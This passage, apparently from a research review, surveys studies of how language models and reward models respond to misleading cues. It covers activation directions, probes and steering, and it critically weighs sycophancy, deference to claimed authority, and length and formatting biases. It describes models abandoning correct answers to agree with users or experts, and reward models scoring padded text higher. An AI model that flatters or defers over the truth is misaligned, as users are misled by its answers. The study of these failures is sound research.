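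The mean AUROC was 0.69 for Mistral, 0.74 for Llama, 0.76 for OLMo, 0.78 for Gemma and 0.82 for Qwen. All 116 combinations of cue, dataset and model did better than random directions. The user's suggestion was among the easiest cues to generalise from, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 for the wrong example. OLMo's fake earlier answers could not be tested this way because the model resisted only 28 of them, and none in two of the datasets.

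These results are far from perfect separation, but they are stronger evidence about the cue's effect than the near-perfect scores probes can reach when separating clean inputs from biased ones.

The researchers also repeated the test one layer at a time. In every tuned model, the AUROC was highest between 55% and 74% of the way through the network. The best single layer scored higher than all the layers combined (0.82 against 0.74 for Llama, and 0.85 against 0.82 for Qwen), probably because the early layers add noise. In the AI judges, steering had its strongest effects in the last two layers, where a vector can act almost directly on the output. The tuned models' peak comes well before the end, which is more consistent with a direction that plays some part in choosing the answer.

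### Subtracting the direction

Gupta and colleagues then subtracted αd from the last token's activations at every layer, again taking the direction d from the other datasets. For each model, they chose the strength α that corrected the most flipped answers while keeping at least 90% of the resisted answers correct.

| Model | Flipped answers corrected | Resisted answers still correct |
|---|---|---|
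| Qwen | 20.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo | 15.7% | 92.8% |
| Gemma | 14.6% | 97.7% |
| Mistral | 13.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama | 7.4% | 96.4% |

Subtracting a random direction of the same strength corrected less than 5% of the wrong answers in every model, so the correction depends on which direction is subtracted. On clean inputs, the models still answered correctly 94% to 98% of the time when the researchers subtracted the particular direction, compared with 99% when they subtracted a random one.

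However, steering left at least 80% of the flipped answers wrong and also made some correct answers wrong. Qwen had 3,677 flipped and 11,906 resisted answers. If the percentages in the table applied equally to all of them, steering would correct about 740 answers and spoil about 620. OLMo would have a much larger net gain, with about 1,120 corrected and 280 spoiled, because it had more flipped answers than resisted ones. These figures are rough because the percentages are averages over datasets of different sizes.

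Subtracting the direction lowered the probability of the cued option by up to 42 percentage points, while adding it raised that probability by at most 7 points. If the direction were all that a model needed to follow a cue, adding it should have a large effect when the model would otherwise not follow the cue. The direction may instead work only in combination with other information, such as which option the cue names.

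That would make sense, because the direction is the same whichever letter the cue suggests. Adding it alone gives the model no information about whether to switch to B or to D.

### Looking for the direction in base models

Gupta and colleagues asked whether tuning creates this susceptibility or whether base models already have it. They ran the base models on the same prompts and found very few flipped answers, except in Qwen. The next table shows their counts, along with flip rates calculated as the number of flipped answers divided by the total number of flipped and resisted answers.

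| Family | Flipped, base | Flipped, tuned | Base count as a share of tuned | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 11 | 5,953 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma | 62 | 5,222 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral | 95 | 5,626 | 1.7% | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo | 280 | 7,146 | 3.9% | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen | 5,580 | 3,677 | 152% | 54% | 24% |

The counts of flipped answers exaggerate the difference between the base and tuned models because the base models had fewer answers that could flip. Mistral's base model had only about an eighth as many flipped and resisted answers combined as its tuned version. Mistral's base model flipped roughly a sixtieth as many answers as the tuned version, and OLMo's a twenty-fifth as many, but both had flip rates roughly an eighth as high, which is still a big difference.

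Qwen's base model flipped more often than its tuned version. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier assistant models to filter the training text and write some of it, so the base model may have learned to behave like an assistant. They had no way to test this explanation.

A base model that hardly ever flips provides too few examples to estimate a direction. The researchers therefore borrowed the labels from the tuned model:

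1. They ran the tuned model and labelled each biased input as flipped or resisted.
2. They gave the same inputs to the base model and recorded its activations.
3. They fitted a direction to the base activations with the tuned model's labels, and tested it on a dataset left out of the fitting.
4. They repeated this with the clean versions of the questions.
5. They subtracted the second AUROC from the first.

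Subtracting the clean result controls for the difficulty of the questions, as described earlier, and leaves a gap that is specific to the cue.

This gap was −0.03 in Qwen and 0.01 to 0.09 in the other four families, though in Mistral it was not distinguishable from zero. In those four, it averaged 0.17 for the user's suggestion and 0.03 for the five other cues tested. The base and tuned directions also had little in common, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10. Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning makes the signal three to five times as strong and changes its direction.

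The amplification figure compares two different measures. For the base models it uses the gap after subtracting the clean result, but for the tuned models it uses the improvement over random directions, without subtracting anything for difficulty. Without the subtraction, the average AUROC for the user's suggestion was 0.70 in the base models and 0.83 in the tuned ones. For the other five cues it was 0.54 and 0.73. The difference is therefore large for most cues but fairly modest for the user's suggestion, the cue people most often associate with sycophancy.

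Using a tuned model's labels for the base model creates another difficulty. The tuned model's activations contain the answer it is about to give, which determines the label, while the base model's activations contain at best that model's own answer. A probe would therefore probably do worse on the base model even if both models represented the cue the same way.

### Do base models really resist?

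A low flip rate can also mean that a base model isn't attempting the question. A model that answers "A" to everything is correct whenever A is correct and still answers "A" after someone suggests C, so the analysis counts it as resisting every cue.

Something like this seems to have affected the results. On the academic questions with the user's suggestion, Llama's base model had 159 flipped and resisted answers, while the tuned version had 971. Yet when Yao and colleagues tested the same two models on academic questions without a cue, the models had similar accuracy, at 64% and 67%. All of Yao and colleagues' prompts end with "Answer:", so even a base model should produce a letter next. Gupta and colleagues describe only an instruction to reply with a letter, and a base model isn't trained to follow instructions.

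Yao and colleagues also reached a different conclusion about base models. They tested 13 models from five lineages, each a series of models leading from one base model to a released assistant. The claim "I think the answer is X" moved every base model towards X, and most of the tuned models changed their answers less often than their base models did. In most cases, the tuned models gave the user's claim at least as much weight as the base models did, but they favoured their original answers much more strongly. The conversation format that assistants use did not explain the result, since the base models behaved similarly with and without it.

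Part of this effect does not depend on the model believing the claim. Even "One of the listed options is X" made the model more likely to choose X, with between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. Such a neutral mention is a useful version of the neutral-insertion control because it names the same letter without endorsing it. Gupta and colleagues' comparison controls for the presence of a letter but cannot distinguish a model that trusts the suggestion from one that repeats a letter it recently read.

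*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) supports the view that tuning strengthens a mechanism already present in the base model. It compares the attention heads that carry a stated opinion in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Many of these heads already did so in the base model, but the ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there, compared with 0.051 in the base model. This is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding of a faint signal for user suggestions in base activations, but less so with their claim that base models barely respond to cues.

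### What one training lineage can show

Tuning starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation then trains it to favour the better of two responses, and some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OLMo's developers published the model after each stage, so Gupta and colleagues could check when the susceptibility appeared.

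The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. (These rates include switches to a third option, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table above.) After supervised fine-tuning, the AUROC on new datasets was already 0.755, compared with 0.759 for the final model, and the directions had an average cosine of 0.83 with those of the final model. The later training stages therefore changed little, which counts against the common view that models learn this behaviour mainly from human preferences between responses.

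Results from one model lineage can show that a large change is possible without preference optimisation, but not that supervised fine-tuning usually causes it or which part of fine-tuning is responsible. Fine-tuning introduced new examples, a new format and instruction-following all at once. If the base model also failed to treat the prompts as questions, some of the change would come from learning to do so.

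Results from other lineages are mixed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three of them on three kinds of sycophancy. On every test, the models' sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning were at least 92% of their scores after preference optimisation, which agrees with the OLMo result. But the base models were already quite sycophantic, and on one test all three scored higher than their fine-tuned versions.

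The most extensive evidence comes from Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, who followed 30 lineages through 741 saved versions. Their questions ask whether an action was morally acceptable, and the user disputes an answer that the researchers wrote for the assistant. OLMo-3 7B began to give in much more often before tuning, when its developers added text with instructions to the training data. Apertus 8B changed at supervised fine-tuning, and K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave in at the earliest version available. A researcher who studied only one of these lineages could therefore have blamed a different stage depending on which one they chose.

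Huang and Cai also found that how often a model gives in to pressure develops separately from which questions it gives in on. In most lineages, the base model did little to help predict which questions would sway the final model, beyond what the final model's answers without pressure already predicted. For Tülu-3, an 8-billion-parameter model, using the version from the preference stage as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using another assistant trained from the same base removed only 19%.

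This affects the test with borrowed labels because, if two assistants built on the same base give in on different questions, the base activations cannot fully predict the labels of both. A small cue-specific gap may therefore arise because tuning determines where a model gives in, even if the base model represents the cue. Huang and Cai did find some predictive information in base activations. In the model families they examined, adding these activations to the prediction removed another 7% to 18% of the error, although activations from unrelated models sometimes helped nearly as much.

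### Do different cues share a direction?

If all seven cues worked through one general tendency to follow hints, their directions should be similar. They are in some models but not in others. In Qwen, the directions for the user's suggestion, the irrelevant fact, the wrong example and the black squares have pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.85. The table compares the same four cues in all five models. Its first two columns of figures are averages over directions from individual datasets, so Qwen's value is a little lower there.

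| Model | Among the four cues | Other pairs of cues | Suggestion and fake earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Mistral | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| OLMo | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.25 |

Gupta and colleagues picked the four cues because they were similar in Qwen, which partly explains the high value for Qwen. A separate test, which used the direction for one cue to predict flips caused by another, gave a similar result, with an average AUROC of 0.79 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama.

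Llama has no such group, but some of its directions are related. Those for the user's suggestion and the irrelevant fact have a cosine of 0.56. Some of the low cosines between other cues could come from poor estimates, because Llama's directions for the same cue sometimes differ considerably between datasets. Their average cosine is 0.23 for the wrong example and 0.22 for the squares. However, poor estimates don't fully explain the low values. If the wrong example and the squares shared a direction, the cosine between their estimates should be about as high as those averages, but it is −0.002.

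The last column compares two similar cues, each of which presents the model with a specific wrong answer. In Llama, the cosine between their directions is −0.25, an angle of about 104 degrees, so they are partly opposed but much closer to perpendicular. Still, this suggests that deferring to a user and sticking to its own earlier answer are different processes in this model. The OLMo figure in that column is less reliable because it is based on only 28 resisted answers.

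Steering gives a different impression of Llama. Subtracting a cue's own direction corrected 29.2% of the answers that cue had flipped, and subtracting another cue's direction corrected 21.9%, three quarters as many. Subtracting a random direction corrected 0.8%. (These figures are higher than those above because the researchers steered more strongly and did not require 90% of the resisted answers to stay correct.) For Qwen, the corresponding figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%.

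These directions are surprisingly good substitutes for one another given how little they have in common. They may share a small component that strongly influences the answer, while the larger remainder has little effect. Their cosine similarity would still be low, because it doesn't account for how much each component affects the answer. Another possibility is that a strong push along any of these directions weakens the influence of the prompt's context in general. The evidence for separate directions is therefore stronger than the evidence for separate mechanisms.

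### The order of the options

A model can also favour an option because of its position, for example by choosing the first one too often. Gupta and colleagues left out this position bias because the benchmark tests it by asking a model to compare two responses, which doesn't fit their format. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space*, had already looked for position directions in three models that answer questions about images.

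Their method, SteerFair, does not require knowing the correct answers. It treats the bias as a set of simple rules, such as "always choose the first option". For each rule, the researchers took questions with the options in different orders and appended the answer that followed the rule, whether or not it was correct. They recorded each attention head's output at the last token and took the top principal component for each rule. They then made the components for the different rules perpendicular, averaged them, and subtracted the result while the model answered new questions.

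Adila and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied with the order of the options. For LLaVA, on yes-or-no questions about the relations between objects in a picture, the standard deviation fell from 12.6 to 5.4 percentage points, while average accuracy hardly changed, from 71.0% to 71.5%. The most striking drop was for InstructBLIP on the same questions, from 24.2 points to 0.6. But lower sensitivity to order is useful only if the model still uses the question, and InstructBLIP's accuracy was only 50.3%. Half of these questions have "yes" as the correct answer, so a model that always said "yes" would get 50% in either order, with no variation.

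It is also unclear what the directions represent. Every example for a rule follows that rule, so once principal component analysis has subtracted the average, the top component could reflect differences between the questions instead of the rule. The method as described has no step for choosing the component's sign, which determines which way to push the activations. A comparison with random directions would help show how much the rules matter.

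The results resemble Gupta and colleagues' in one respect: the activations for "choose the first option" and "choose the last option" varied along nearly perpendicular directions, so even position bias may be more than one bias. SteerFair also worked less well when questions had more options. Adila and colleagues suspect that averaging is the cause, because each rule makes up a smaller share of the final vector as the number of rules grows.

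### Answers without reasoning

Gupta and colleagues' models all have 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and are much smaller than leading models. Larger models still seem to be susceptible to misleading cues. Yao and colleagues found that a user's suggestion considerably influenced Llama and Qwen models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. They did not examine activations, so larger models may represent the cue differently.

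The experiments also examine only the last token, where the model settles on a letter, so they don't show how information about the cue reached that position. A direction found there could combine the effects of several earlier processes, which might explain why the same steering can affect cues with different directions.

The most important limit is that the models had to answer immediately. Gupta and colleagues report that in a pilot where the models reasoned first, the direction was much weaker and mostly unrelated to the one for immediate answers, but they did not publish the figures. Chua and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 show that written reasoning does not protect a model from these cues. A cue might instead influence which arguments the model writes, so that its reasoning already supports the wrong option by the time it answers.

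## Sycophancy and deference to authority

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than tell the truth. The suggested answers in the multiple-choice tests can trigger it. A model is also sycophantic when it accepts a false premise, praises poor work or drops a correct answer after the user objects. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts praise and encouragement as sycophantic only if they could mislead the user.

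Sycophantic behaviours don't always change together. Yang and colleagues found that validation of the user rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, while acceptance of the user's framing was high throughout training in most models. If a single direction in a model's activations controlled all of these behaviours, researchers could measure or reduce sycophancy with one vector.

### True agreement, false agreement and praise

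*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true one. In sycophantic praise, it gives the user an exaggerated compliment, such as "You are fantastic", whatever the answer. The researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For each behaviour, they computed the difference between the mean activations for examples with and without it. Most of their results are for Qwen3-30B, but the geometry was similar in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

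The directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2–10, which fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Steering mainly changed the targeted behaviour. Adding the sycophantic agreement direction to Qwen3-30B changed sycophantic agreement by 17 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the more affected of the other two behaviours by 1 point. Steering praise in Llama-3.1-8B was less selective, changing praise by 39 points and other behaviour by 8.

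This is good evidence that praise is separate. The two kinds of agreement may have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model represents agreement with the user along a vector a, and the truth of the answer along a perpendicular vector t. Genuine agreement then points along a + t and sycophantic agreement along a − t, and their cosine is

(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

This is 1 in early layers, if the model does not yet represent whether the answer is true, and 0 once t is as long as a. Steering would also look selective, because adding a − t, the agreement signal minus the truth signal, pushes the model towards both agreeing and giving a false answer. Both pushes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they work against each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement may hardly change. The results therefore fit an explanation with one signal for agreement and one for truth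 about as well as they fit a separate mechanism for sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

Steering against a vector that mixes sycophantic agreement with agreement on facts can make a model less likely to agree with correct statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering against a difference-of-means vector reduced agreement with the two sides of contested opinions by 92% and 75%, but also reduced agreement with correct statements of hard fact by 20%.

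### Three motives for giving in

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for different kinds of sycophantic agreement in Gemma-2-9B. They wrote instructions for three personas: one that gives in out of warmth, one to win approval, and one to avoid conflict. They combined each persona with 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking an employee to approve misleading results. They then took each activation and subtracted the one for the same situation with a balanced, honest persona.

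Jain and colleagues found that a linear probe identified the persona perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer they sampled. GPT-4o-mini, reading only the replies, named the right persona 57.8% of the time. They conclude that similar-looking replies come from distinct internal states.

The accuracies of GPT-4o-mini and the probe are hard to compare. GPT-4o-mini chose among five personas, including the honest one and an explicitly anti-sycophantic one, so guessing would give 20%. It also worked from a description of the task, while the probe had thousands of labelled examples. More importantly, each persona's instructions contain different words, so the probe could succeed by detecting which instructions were in the prompt. Its accuracy therefore mainly reflects the presence of these cues.

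The researchers tried to rule this out with 80 scenarios that had no persona instructions. Twenty involved a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, twenty a chance of reward, twenty a threat of confrontation, and twenty no pressure. A new probe distinguished the three kinds of pressure with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, but it may have been detecting the different events in the scenarios. Testing the original probe on the scenarios is a better check. Its accuracy was close to chance (33%) at most layers when applied directly. After the researchers standardised the persona and scenario activations separately, it was 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. The two sets of activations therefore seem to have something in common, although the test covers only 60 scenarios.

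The three personas' displacements at layer 18 were also similar, with cosines of 0.63 to 0.87 between them. Adding eight directions for the approval-seeking persona reproduced 98% of its effect on behaviour, but removing directions of this kind from any persona had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. As with the AI judges, a direction that is enough to produce a behaviour may not be necessary for it.

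### Facts and opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether giving in about a fact resembles giving in about an opinion. In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user objects. The model then writes the next reply. For each model and each type of giving in, they compared activations from the end of 500 replies in which the model gave in with those from 500 in which it did not. The table shows the AUROC of their probes.

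| Training data | Test data | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Facts | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinions | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Steering gave similar results. The steering vectors for facts and opinions had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, steering with the matching vector changed the rate of giving in by 22 points for facts and 59 for opinions. Steering with the other type's vector changed it by only 11 and 19 points. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma has one largely shared representation for both types, while Llama's two representations are more distinct. In the multiple-choice results, too, different cues had less similar directions in Llama than in Gemma.

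In the last two rows, however, a single linear probe reads both types in Llama with an AUROC of 0.92. One probe can read two types that the model represents differently, because two nearly perpendicular shifts can both lie on the same side of one boundary. The activations come from after the reply, so the probes may partly detect wording such as "you're right", and they do not show what led the model to give in.

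Whether there is one direction or several therefore depends on the behaviours, the model and the method. Some models may have no useful direction, as *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports.

### How the answer changes in the late layers

Researchers often use the logit lens to see at which layer a user's opinion takes effect. It applies the model's output matrix to activations from intermediate layers, which gives a score, or logit, for each possible next token, including the answer letters A, B, C and D. These scores are only a rough guide, because the output matrix is suited to the last layer and earlier layers may hold the answer in a different form.

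Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put "I believe the right answer is" and a wrong letter before academic multiple-choice questions. Seven models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers computed a decision score for each option x at every layer:

(logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

Neither the correct answer nor the user's scored clearly higher in the first ten layers. The scores separated at around layers 16–19. The correct answer scored higher when the prompt included no opinion from the user, but when it included one, the user's answer scored higher and was dominant from about layer 19.

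When the opinion was present, the correct answer never gained a strong lead at any layer. The opinion seems to have prevented the usual preference for the correct answer from forming, perhaps because the opinion came before the question. The paper's title suggests a different process, in which the model first reaches the correct answer and then switches away from it.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, followed medical licensing questions with hints such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." Their results looked more like the hint overriding the correct answer. For Gemma-2-9B, they trained a probe to read the correct letter from activations without the hint, then applied it to activations with the hint. When the hint changed the model's answer, the probe's accuracy fell from over 90% to about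 5% around layer 28 of 42. When the model resisted the hint, accuracy stayed high. Using the logit lens, they found the change at layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-8B.

Joswin and colleagues' probe results don't establish their conclusion that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer. In late layers, a probe trained on clean inputs can succeed by detecting the letter the model is about to write, which on a flipped question is wrong by definition. A new probe trained on biased activations might still find the correct letter. An example in the paper supports this possibility. When Gemma reasoned step by step about a diabetic patient, it worked out the right urine values despite the hint, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them.

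The researchers also added each question's own displacement to its clean activation at the layer where the answer changed. This reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips, while adding the average displacement reproduced at most 7%. They infer that there is no general direction for trusting authority more. But a displacement this late in the network probably includes the switch from one answer letter to another, such as from C to B. These switches differ between questions and largely cancel in the average. A general signal could still exist in earlier layers, or in the same layer alongside the change of letter.

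### "I believe" and "they believe"

Wang and colleagues also compared first-person opinions ("I am a professor ... and I believe") with third-person ones ("A professor ... and they believe"). All seven models agreed more often with the first-person version, by 13.6% on average.

To compare the two internally, the researchers applied the logit lens to inputs with and without an opinion and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

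Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P and Q are the two probability distributions over next tokens, and the divergence is 0 if they are identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, both kinds of opinion had little effect until about layer 24. After that, the divergence rose faster for "I believe" and reached a much higher peak.

This measures how much the decoded prediction changes, not the length of the displacement. Some of the larger divergence may simply reflect that more answers changed. The measure would also miss a long displacement that didn't affect the output.

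Wang and colleagues suggest that models treat "I believe" as a direct appeal from the user and "they believe" as a more detached report. They base this on research about people and did not test it. Three of the seven models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) showed the same pattern without being trained to be helpful to users, so such training is not needed to produce it. In those models, the pattern might come from the training text or from how easily they copy a letter from each sentence.

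### Do models register authority?

Wang and colleagues found that claimed expertise made almost no difference, while Joswin and colleagues found a large effect. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Academic questions (Wang) | Medical questions (Joswin) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose opinion | The user's | Someone else's |
| Levels of expertise | Beginner, intermediate and advanced | Four stages from first-year medical student to board-certified physician |
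| Field of expertise | Often unrelated to the question | Medicine |
| Position of the opinion | Before the question | After the options |
| Models | Seven, including Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B |
| Effect of expertise | At most 4.4 percentage points in any model | Large for the physician, small for the first-year student |

When a physician suggested a wrong answer to questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, Llama still answered 15% correctly, Qwen 29% and Gemma 34%. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference between models cannot fully explain why their results disagree. Joswin and colleagues argue that the earlier prompts described competence rather than social roles, with phrases like "able to work independently on common tasks". This isn't entirely fair, since one of the advanced users was a professor. A better explanation seems to be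 that the advanced users' fields were unrelated to the questions, because a computer scientist's view on biology deserves little extra weight, while a physician's opinion on a medical question is evidence about the answer.

The behavioural results are compatible, but showing which feature matters would take an experiment that changed one feature at a time. The size of the effect also varies between models. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), one model adopted a medical student's wrong answer 5.9% of the time and a specialist's 16.7% of the time, while Qwen3.7-plus adopted wrong answers most often when they came from an attending physician, at 10.1%.

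The claims about activations conflict more directly. Wang and colleagues conclude that models do not encode expertise, because the three levels of claimed expertise overlap in a PCA plot of Llama's last layer. The averages for these levels have cosines of 0.90 to 0.997 with one another and −0.96 to −1.00 with the average for opinions that claim no expertise. These values are extreme partly because PCA subtracts the overall average. If the four groups are equally large, their averages then add up to zero, so when three are similar, the fourth has to point almost the opposite way. Overlap in a PCA plot is also weak evidence that a feature is absent, as discussed earlier. Training a probe to distinguish beginners from experts would be a better test.

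Joswin and colleagues report that the physician's average displacement in Gemma had a length of 61.2, compared with 40.6 to 44.7 for the other three people. But they measured it at the layer where answers change, and the physician changed far more of the model's answers. The extra length may reflect those changed answers rather than a representation of authority.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) provide stronger evidence that models represent who makes a claim. They asked models trivia questions with a note attributing the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user claiming to be an expert. The note citing a verified source flipped 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. A factual control note in the same format flipped at most 2.9%.

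For several open models, researchers estimated a source direction and a user direction by subtracting activations without a note from activations with one. They then removed one direction at a time, replacing each activation h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the unit vector in that direction. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the source by 70 percentage points and with the user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. The separation was less clear in OLMo-3.1-32B, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did.

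The two directions had cosines of 0.90 to 0.99, so the small difference between them seems to matter a lot. In the multiple-choice tests on Llama, by contrast, directions with low cosines could replace one another fairly well in steering. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor predictor of whether two directions have the same effect.

Kumar and Chopra also built a vector from the difference between the source and user notes, after removing what the notes had in common. They added it to the activations at the note's tokens, leaving the text unchanged. In all three models tested, shifting a source note's activations toward those of a user note closed 55% to 61% of the gap in agreement between the two kinds of note. This is good evidence that these models represent where a claim comes from and use that information. It does not directly contradict Wang and colleagues' result, which is about how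 expert the user claims to be.

### Mechanisms that outlast the behaviour

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that the internal signals associated with sycophancy can persist after training makes a model less sycophantic. He compared prompts in which the user states a wrong answer with prompts in which the user states a correct one, and ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between the two. He did the same for true and false statements with no user opinion. Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top-ranked heads appeared in both rankings.

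The clearest comparison is between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta trained from the same base model. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the number of shared attention heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement with false claims by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one.

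Pandey also trained two smaller models against sycophancy. The sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts still transferred to true and false statements about as well as before, and their AUROC changed by less than 0.026. In a control, similar training on neutral examples changed AUROC by less than 0.002.

Pandey describes this as training that masks a sycophancy mechanism without removing it. But silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements stayed at about 70%, which suggests that the heads instead help the model resist false claims. A model that has become less sycophantic should keep such a mechanism, and the larger effect in Llama-3.3 may mean that it relies on the mechanism more.

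The title's claim that models know they are wrong also needs a closer test. The directions average over all prompts, including those on which the model corrected the user. They show that models usually distinguish false claims from true ones, but not that the error signal was present when a model agreed with a false claim. Comparing the signal when models agreed with when they corrected the user would help test this. The result may also be specific to facts, because the direction for agreement on contested opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors, with cosines below 0.14 in magnitude.

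These results show that activations can be a misleading sign of bias, because an internal signal can persist after the cue has lost most of its effect. A model can also be biased without the detected direction causing it. In Gemma-4-26B, Kumar and Chopra found a direction that tracked whether a note endorsed an answer. The model followed wrong sources on 58.7% of trivia questions, and removing the direction only lowered this to 55.8%.

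## Length, style and formatting in reward models

A reward model computes its score from its last activation in one simple operation, so a cue's effect is easier to trace than in a chat model or an AI judge. Its biases can also spread to the models that developers train with it. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that people preferred the longer of two responses 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as other features that can raise a reward.

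### From activation to reward

Most reward models are language models in which developers have replaced the output matrix with a single weight vector w. The model reads a prompt and a response and computes

r = w·h + b

where h is the last token's activation after the final layer and b is a constant. Developers train it on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. The model's probability for that preference is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), so only the difference between the two rewards matters.

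If a surface cue displaces the activation by d, the reward changes by exactly

w·(h + d) − w·h = w·d

Researchers had to steer AI judges to find out whether a displacement could affect the score. With a reward model, they can take the dot product of the displacement d and the reward weights w. A displacement perpendicular to w leaves the reward unchanged, even if it is large and a probe detects it easily. This applies only to the final activation, and the layers that produce d are as complicated as those in any other transformer.

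Removing a direction p of length 1 from h, as Kumar and Chopra did with their source direction, has the same effect on the reward as changing the weights from w to w − (w·p)p. For example, suppose activations have two entries, one for formatting and one for correctness, with w = (1, 2) and b = 0. The table shows the rewards before and after removing each of two directions.

| Response | Activation | Original reward | Without (1, 0) | Without (3, 1) |
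|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, plain | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, formatted | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Correct, formatted | (3, 1) | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The original model scores a wrong but formatted response above a correct plain one. Removing the formatting direction, (1, 0), fixes this and leaves the weight on correctness unchanged. But a researcher who compared correct formatted responses with wrong plain ones would estimate the direction as (3, 1), scaled to length 1. Removing that direction changes the weights to (−0.5, 1.5), so formatting now lowers the score and correctness raises it by less than before. The result depends on whether the examples used to find the direction differ only in the cue.

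### Length and hedging in current models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three recent ones from the developer Skywork, a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. To study length, they collected correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had a language model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words.

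The length direction is the difference between the mean activations of padded and unpadded correct solutions, and it was removed from the final activation. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Unpadded, before | Unpadded, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
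| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

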